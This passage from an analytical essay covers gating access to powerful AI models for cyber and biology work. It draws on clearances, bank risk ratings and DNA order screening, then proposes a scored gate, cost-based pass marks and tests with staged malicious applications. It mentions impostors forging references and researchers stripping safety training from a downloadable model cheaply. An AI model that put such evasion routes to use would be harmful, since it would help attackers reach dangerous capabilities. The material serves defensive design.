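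A decision to grant access is hard to blame for later misconduct if the person had no bad intentions at the time. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. Neither a formula nor an adjudicator in 1962 could have detected a plan he formed 23 years later. This is one reason agencies now check cleared people's records continuously.

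Clearances also have the selective-labels problem. Agencies never learn how the people they refused would have behaved, so cases like Ames's can't establish how well adjudicators choose.

### Bank risk ratings

Banks come closest to using a points table. An American bank must verify a new customer's identity and understand what the account is for, so that it can assess the customer's risk. Many banks rate this risk as low, medium or high, based on facts such as occupation, country, type of account and expected payments. The rules don't prescribe a formula, so two banks can rate the same customer differently.

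The rating mainly determines how closely the bank checks a customer. A salaried teacher might only have to show identification, while a money-transfer business may have to explain where its funds come from and provide new documents every year. Software then monitors transactions and raises alerts. An employee examines each alert and decides whether to report it to the authorities. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about a report, so a person who loses an account may never find out why.

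Most of the alerts that banks review do not lead to a report of suspicious activity. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, 19 institutions said that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If the same share of all the reports led to an inquiry, that would be about one inquiry for every 600 alerts.

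The waste is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Several alerts can feed into one report, and investigators may search old reports without contacting the bank. The institute also wants lighter rules, so it has a reason to show that the work achieves little. But even if the number of useful alerts were ten times as high, more than 98 per cent of alerts would still lead to nothing.

An alert does an honest customer little harm if an employee dismisses it, but much more if the customer loses the account. GAO surveyed banks along the south-western border and reported in 2018 that about 80 per cent of them had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers attracted closer attention from regulators. Many of those customers ran lawful businesses that handle a lot of cash.

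The British visa tool had a similar flaw. A bank is supposed to check customers with a high risk rating more closely, but a small business may not bring in enough to cover the cost of the checks. The bank can then save money by closing the account, even if it thinks the customer is probably honest. A developer could face the same temptation with freelancers like Petrie, who pay for one subscription but may take as long to vet as a company that buys a thousand.

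### Who may order DNA?

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Someone who wanted to build a virus could try to order its DNA this way, so the main suppliers check both orders and customers. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes one such check. The researchers used Google's Gemini to design short DNA strands that would bind to harmless human proteins. Their supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, automatically screened both the researchers and the sequences under an industry protocol and a US government framework.

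If software finds that an ordered sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism, the supplier has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. An employee may check that the laboratory exists and that the customer works there, and ask for the purpose of the research and evidence of biosafety approval. If doubts remain, US guidance advises suppliers not to fill the order and to contact the FBI. A vaccine researcher at a well-known university can usually answer these questions easily, while a new company in rented laboratory space may have an equally good reason for its order but much less evidence to offer.

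American suppliers have mostly screened voluntarily. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) reported that industry leaders wanted the government to set a minimum standard. President Biden's executive order on AI that year moved towards one by making screened DNA a condition of federally funded research, but the condition didn't cover buyers who paid with private money. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework that had come out of it. The aptamer researchers call their supplier's screening "mandatory", but a company can impose screening on its customers even if no law requires it.

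Researchers have begun to use language models to screen orders. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) combined the scores of five models with two measures of how closely an order resembles known hazards. The models judged sequences, not customers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could replace the employee who calls the laboratory. To test that, a supplier would have to give models and human screeners the same customer files, including some from impostors.

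Hasan's method is still relevant to access programmes, because it can guarantee an upper limit on the average share of hazards that a screen misses. It does this by setting the threshold on known hazards that it holds back for the purpose. With *n* of these, the guaranteed limit can't be lower than

1 / (*n* + 1).

In Hasan's test, the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee was 1.77 per cent, which corresponds to about 55 hazards. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 would take 999 hazards. A developer that ran 50 staged applications could not use this method to guarantee a miss rate below about 2 per cent, even if its reviewers stopped all 50.

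The guarantee is also much weaker when new hazards differ from the old ones. When Hasan tested the screen on families of organisms that were new to it, the guaranteed limit rose to between 24 and 49 per cent. Searching hazard lists alone was worse, since it could meet the target only by flagging every harmless sequence too. An access programme would have the same difficulty with an attacker whose methods its testers had not anticipated.

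### What differs for AI access

The pathogen programme handles a few thousand approvals a year. A developer that accepts applications from individuals could receive many more, and it has less time for each one. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, which is too short to interview an applicant's old colleagues. Banks are a closer model for this volume. They check most customers quickly and rely on monitoring afterwards.

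A developer also doesn't have access to the FBI's records. It can ask Petrie for a passport and a selfie, but it can't run her fingerprints through criminal databases. If it copied the nine categories, it would have to rely on her own answers for several of them, and an attacker could easily lie.

AI developers can monitor the people they give access to much more easily than laboratories can. Laboratories can't count pathogens the way warheads are counted, partly because, as the NSABB pointed out, anyone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. Fort Detrick would have struggled to notice the loss of the few spores a thief would need. An AI company can record every request to a model on its own servers, unless it has exempted the customer from data retention, but it can't see what the customer does with the answers.

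An AI developer can also close an account in seconds, whereas a DNA supplier can't recall a vial it has delivered and a government can't make a spy forget what he has read. The developer can reopen the account just as quickly. A mistaken suspension might set Petrie back a week's work, while a microbiologist who wrongly loses her approval may lose her job.

The longer the misuse takes, the more monitoring can make up for a lenient gate. Suppose that monitoring has a 10 per cent chance each day of exposing an attacker, and that the developer then cuts him off at once. An attacker who needs the model for 20 days has about a 12 per cent chance of finishing, compared with 90 per cent for one who needs it for a single day. Closing his account afterwards won't take back the code the model has already written for him.

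## What would a scored gate for a powerful AI model look like?

Several groups have published designs for deciding who may use restricted AI models. Most specify what staff should check, but leave staff to judge whether the answers justify access.

### What the published proposals fix

The most detailed design comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts AI tools for biology into four levels of risk. Applicants must prove more to download a whole model than to use it through the developer's servers, where staff can watch what they do and stop them.

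| Risk level of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Such users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to use the tool |

The checks are cumulative. To establish that someone is identifiable and legitimate, staff confirm an email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish that the person has a reason to use the model, staff also do a stricter identity check and look for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. To establish that the person has a specific project, they also look at funding documents or call a colleague who knows the plans.

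Staff have to use judgement to settle the tool's risk level and the applicant's status, but after that the table determines the answer. For example, an applicant without publications can offer "a reasonable explanation" instead, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Carter and Butchello say that the checks aren't prescriptive and that decisions will depend on "the good-faith judgments of those making the decisions". They left room for judgement because people they interviewed worried that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer ones, particularly in poorer countries. But a rule can also give applicants from newer institutions some flexibility by accepting several kinds of proof for the same item, without leaving every decision to staff's discretion.

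*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions do most of the vetting. A biologist applies through her university, which confirms her identity and vouches for her project. The developer then screens the model's outputs and monitors her behaviour over time. The fixed criteria exclude people and organisations on US sanctions, terrorism and export-control lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. Developers decide which institutions to trust, institutions decide whom to vouch for, and a person must review the evidence before anyone loses access.

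An institution knows its staff better than a distant developer does, but it can be wrong about them. Bruce Ivins worked at an Army laboratory that would presumably have vouched for him. Independent researchers would need a sponsor. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, though it may only mean that the person has no contacts there. They also want developers to share lists of people who have lost access. This would stop an attacker from switching to another company's model, but a mistaken ban would also shut an honest scientist out of every developer that shares the lists.

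In cybersecurity, the differential access strategy rates organisations on maturity, meaning how safely they could use a powerful model, and criticality, meaning how much depends on the organisation. A large operating-system company scores high on both, while a small water utility may be critical but need help before it can use the model safely. The strategy sets some minimum conditions, such as no history of malicious behaviour, but developers still have to decide how much criticality makes up for a lack of maturity. In a proposal published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees call for a public process to decide who is eligible and what happens to participants who break the rules. They would base eligibility on how much damage would result if an organisation were disrupted, which would presumably help Comcast.

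The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, comes closest to asking for a scored gate. It is building an AI platform to speed up the response to new diseases. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* calls for "pre-defining clear, objective criteria" for access at every level. But it also reports that experts at CEPI's meetings wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context. The two demands are compatible if the criteria are fixed and the acceptable evidence varies. For example, in a country without a searchable company register, a ministry of health could confirm a laboratory's work.

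Parts of these designs are already in use. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires registration with an institutional email address, and Microsoft has announced tiered access to sensitive data from a study of DNA screening. But the complete designs are still mostly plans. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews and a workshop, not on a trial. A month after their report, Jaime Yassif wrote that NTI would next work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice. Carter and Olsen say technical development of CEPI's platform is "just beginning". An earlier design, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), is by its own description "only a high-level proposal".

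### An illustrative gate

The gate described here is invented, and nobody has tested it. It has two tiers, one for defensive work and one for authorised attacks.

The programme first rules out anyone who fails the identity check, appears on a government sanctions list, submits a forged document, or has demonstrably sold stolen data or access to hacked systems. It does not exclude anyone because of their nationality. Everyone must sign in with a hardware key, which the programme posts to applicants who don't have one. A key earns no points because anybody can buy one, but it makes accounts harder to steal.

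Applicants who clear the bars get up to two points on each of five items.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of work | Nothing staff can confirm | One credited vulnerability, or one referee who has seen the work | Two or more of these |
| Backing | Nobody answers for the applicant | One client or sponsor does | An employer or two clients do |
| Permission | None | For some systems, or only for the applicant's own | For every system, confirmed by the owners |
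| Purpose | Vague | Plausible but general | A specific task that needs this tier |
| Past conduct | A sanction without a good explanation | A sanction with a confirmed explanation, or too little history | At least a year's history and no sanction |

The items count equally because, as the research on simple formulas found, carefully chosen weights would add little. (Strictly, the designers should also check that scores on each item vary by about the same amount. If nearly everyone gets two points for purpose, that item will hardly affect the ranking.)

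The pass mark is six for the defensive tier and nine for the attack tier. If a total is within one point of the mark, a second reviewer rates the file without seeing the first ratings, and the average of the two totals must reach the mark. Staff may then overrule the result only because of a verified fact that the table doesn't cover.

Here are first ratings for Petrie and the four applicants who tried the earlier table.

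| Applicant | Record | Backing | Permission | Purpose | Conduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Hospital engineer in Kenya | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Student | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Former government analyst | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dishonest tester at a bank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Petrie gets two points for her credited vulnerabilities and one because the client who signed her letter agrees to answer for her. She gets one for permission, since the other client still hasn't signed. A reviewer calls the server's owner, who confirms his thank-you note, so she loses one point rather than two for her suspension. Her total of seven is close enough to six for a second review. Suppose the second reviewer thinks the client barely knows her, and so gives her no points for backing. Her average is then 6.5, and she gets the defensive tier, which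 covers the malware analysis and patch checking she applied to do.

She doesn't get the attack tier, but the reason is easy to explain. She would have nine points if her second client signed and agreed to answer for her.

Petrie's success is no evidence that the gate works, because it's easy to design a table around an applicant one already likes. A developer should settle the table's items before opening the files it will use to test them. The student only just passes, with exactly six points. If a second reviewer gave her purpose one point less, her score would drop to 5.5 and she would fail. The analyst could pass if one client gave her a specific job, signed for every system and agreed to answer for her.

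An impostor with a year-old account, a good story and his own test machine would get five points. One forged reference that staff failed to check would raise his score to six. The tester at the bank is a harder problem because she reaches the attack tier with entirely genuine papers, and a second reviewer would see the same ones.

### Setting the pass mark from costs

The pass marks of six and nine are arbitrary until the developer decides how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant would misuse the model. If the programme admits her, the expected cost is *p* × C_misuse. If it refuses her, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_refusal, because refusing her does harm only if she is honest. It should therefore refuse her when

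*p* × C_misuse > (1 − *p*) × C_refusal,

which is the same as

*p* > C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_misuse).

If one misuse is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, the programme should refuse anyone whose probability of misuse is above 1 in 1,001.

In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the screen flagged eight attackers and 500 honest people, and passed two attackers and 9,490 honest people. The next table shows the total harm from each of three policies, counting one wrongful refusal as one unit.

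| Cost of one misuse | Admit everyone | Refuse those flagged | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **500** | 600 | 9,990 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | **2,500** | 9,990 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 20,500 | **9,990** |

If a misuse does less harm than 62.5 wrongful refusals (500 divided by 8), the programme would do better to admit everyone, including those the screen flags. If it does more harm than 4,745 wrongful refusals (9,490 divided by 2), the programme refuses even the people who pass under this rule, although only 2 in 9,492 of them are malicious. For example, if a wrongful refusal does $2,000 of harm, those limits are $125,000 and about $9.5 million.

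Without the screen, the programme would have to close if one misuse would do more harm than 999 wrongful refusals. With it, the programme can stay open even if a misuse would do nearly five times that much harm, so the screen helps considerably even though its flags are nearly always wrong.

A programme that has applicants' scores, and not just whether they passed, can raise the pass mark, which is better than closing. The choice of mark then depends on the risk posed by applicants right at the mark, not the average risk of everyone below it. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the best mark for a screen of this quality changes with the harm misuse would cause, as follows.

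| Cost of one misuse | Honest applicants refused | Attackers admitted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 3.8 |
| 370 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,070 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 2,750 | 0.3 |

A programme that refuses 500 honest people turns away, on average, 62 or 63 of them for each attacker it stops. Among the applicants it only just refuses, however, there are about 370 honest people for each attacker, so the programme is acting as if one misuse were about 370 times as bad as one wrongful refusal.

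To turn this into points, the developer could score 1,000 past applications. Since nearly everyone it refuses will be honest, it can set the pass mark by the share of applicants it is willing to turn away. If one misuse of the defensive tier is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, the pass mark should exclude roughly the lowest-scoring 15 of the 1,000. If one misuse of the attack tier is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, it should exclude roughly the lowest 107. Because there are only eleven possible totals, the developer would have to use the pass mark that comes closest to excluding these numbers.

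These figures also assume an unusually good screen. If the screen were no better than the instruments used to predict violence, and letting in an attacker were counted as 1,000 times as bad as refusing an honest applicant, the best passing mark would refuse about 36 per cent of honest applicants and still let in three or four out of ten attackers.

The right pass mark depends as much on the base rate of malicious applicants as on the harm done by each kind of mistake. If only one of the 10,000 applicants were malicious instead of ten, the programme could admit the people who pass unless one misuse was worse than about 47,000 wrongful refusals. No developer has published a base rate, so nobody can calculate the right mark to the nearest point. But staff who disagree about an applicant can still work out whether they disagree about her risk or about how harmful misuse and wrongful refusals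 are, and executives can settle the question of harm once for everybody.

The rule also accounts for the good an applicant could do, which OpenAI considers for Daybreak and which is known as criticality in differential access. Suppose that one misuse is as bad as 1,000 ordinary refusals, but refusing the maintainer of a widely used encryption library does 50 times the usual harm. The programme should then admit her unless the chance of misuse is above 50/1,050, or about 5 per cent. The threshold for an ordinary applicant would be about 0.1 per cent. The programme should lower her pass mark rather than give her extra points for trustworthiness, because her importance is not evidence of her honesty. If an attacker could use her account to tamper with the library, her importance would also make misuse more harmful.

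In estimating both harms, the programme should count only the difference its decision makes. Admitting an attacker adds little harm if he could do the same damage with a model he can download for free, and so does refusing Petrie if Petrie could do the same work with another company's model.

### Reducing the damage from a wrong approval

A developer can improve on the limits above without getting better at recognising attackers, by making each misuse less harmful. Suppose an attacker with unrestricted, unmonitored use of a model would do as much harm as 50,000 wrongful refusals. That is more than ten times the level at which the rule refuses even people who pass the screen.

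First, the developer could give most applicants a limited tier. In Anthropic's test of multistage attacks, the model completed 34 of 50 runs under Red Team Access and four of 50 under Defense Access. If harm is proportional to completed attacks, moving someone from the higher tier to the lower one cuts the expected harm from misuse by about 88 per cent, from 50,000 to 5,900. Monitoring and revocation could reduce it further. In the earlier example, an attacker who needed the model for 20 days had only a 12 per cent chance of finishing under monitoring. That would bring the expected harm down to about 700, which is low enough for the programme to admit the people who pass.

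The estimate is generous, because it assumes an interrupted attack does no harm and monitoring works equally well against every attacker. Against someone who needs the model for a single day, monitoring would reduce the 5,900 only to about 5,300, which is still too high for the original pass mark. Monitoring will also sometimes suspend honest users by mistake.

A clear statement of purpose makes monitoring more useful. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose outputs resemble viral proteins. A reviewer can quickly let her continue if she said she was developing an influenza vaccine, but has reason to investigate if she said she was studying mitochondria. The purpose item in Petrie's new table is easy to fake, so it is weak evidence about her when she applies, but staff could compare it with her later work.

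In biology, developers can limit the subjects on which a model will help each tier of users. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides 542 test questions into three sets. The 249 most dangerous cover matters such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. A model should refuse to answer these even for verified researchers, except biosecurity specialists who have passed further vetting. Another 149 cover research that has legitimate uses but could help an attacker, and a model should answer these for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless enough to answer for everyone. An impostor who got through the researchers' gate would therefore get answers to the second set but not the first. The protection is weaker if the impostor can put the refused questions to another company's model, which Marshall and colleagues recognise as a problem when developers' safeguards differ.

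For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer could keep the model to itself and sell the results. It might run a simulated attack on a power company's network, for example, and send the company a report of the weaknesses it found. A dishonest employee at the power company could misuse the report but couldn't use the model to attack anyone else. But the power company would have to give the developer access to its sensitive systems.

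Of these measures, only the choice of subject works reliably once a customer has downloaded the model, and even that may not last. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a downloadable Meta model for less than $200 of computing. The developer can no longer monitor the customer or cut off access, so the potential harm from misuse stays high. The cost rule therefore supports NTI's decision to demand more of people who want the full model.

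Toh and Jain's own rule puts a model in the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety. A developer therefore couldn't get a dangerous model into a low tier by calling it educational. The rule errs on the side of caution, but unlike the cost rule, it doesn't account for how much good the model could do in the lower tier.

### How to test the gate

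A developer could run the table in the background for a few months before relying on it. Reviewers would decide as they do now, while other staff scored the same files without affecting the outcome. This would show how often the two methods disagree and on which applicants, but not which method is right. The developer needs the following tests to find that out, and should continue them after launch.

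| Test | Size | Result that calls for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Blind double review of random files | 200 files | The two reviewers reach different decisions on more than one file in ten |
| Logged overrides | Every override | The same valid reason comes up five times |
| Staged applications, by score and by free judgement | 80 malicious files per tier | Free judgement catches clearly more at the same rate of false refusals |
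| In-depth audit of random refusals | 100 refused applicants | One item causes most of the wrongful refusals |
| Refusal rates by type of applicant | About 435 of each type | One type has twice the refusal rate of another without good evidence of higher risk |

The double reviews should cover files from the whole range of totals, not only those near the mark. Staff should compare ratings item by item, because two reviewers can reach the same total for different reasons. If reviewers disagree mostly about backing, the developer can rewrite that item with examples. The differences also show whether a one-point margin for second reviews is wide enough. If the gap between two reviewers' totals has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, each reviewer's noise is about one point (1.4/√2). If the noise is much larger than that, the margin should be widened so that more applicants get a second reviewer.

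Each entry in the override log should record the table's total, the decision, the fact used to justify it, how staff checked that fact, and whether the reviewer disagreed about the risk or about the benefit.

The staged applications are the most important test, because they let the developer compare the table directly with holistic judgement. One group of reviewers scores the files with the table, and another reads the same files and rates each applicant's suspiciousness from 0 to 100 without it. Both groups also get a few hundred files from applicants whose honesty the developer has checked thoroughly. The developer then sets both methods to refuse the same share of honest applicants, say 5 per cent, because otherwise the stricter method would look better. It then counts the staged attackers each method catches. With 80 malicious files, the developer would have about an 80 per cent chance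 of detecting a difference between a method that catches 80 per cent of them and one that catches 60 per cent.

The testers should use different methods, such as a forged client letter, a borrowed identity, or genuine papers with a false purpose. An average across methods could hide that the table stops every forger but no insiders. If a staged application succeeds, the tester's account should stay switched off so that the test doesn't create a new way in.

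To audit refusals, staff would pick 100 refused applicants at random and spend perhaps a day on each, calling clients and asking the applicant to explain past work. If 90 turned out to be legitimate, the share of legitimate applicants among all those refused would probably be between 83 and 94 per cent. The developer should admit those 90. The audit can't prove that they have good intentions, and it would catch few attackers. Its main use is to find out why honest people fail. If 60 of the 90 had been refused because no employer or client would vouch for them, the developer would need to look at the backing item first.

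Comparing refusal rates between types of applicant requires a larger number of applicants. If the programme refuses 5 per cent of employees and 10 per cent of freelancers, it needs about 435 of each to have a good chance of detecting the gap. It should also compare refusal rates between countries, and between large and small organisations. A small programme may need years to collect that many applicants from poorer countries, so it could combine several countries at first. If it finds a gap, it can rescore the old files, leaving out one item at a time, to see which item produces the gap.

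The developer should write down in advance which results would make it change the table or abandon it. Otherwise, staff who spent months designing the gate will be tempted to explain away a bad result.
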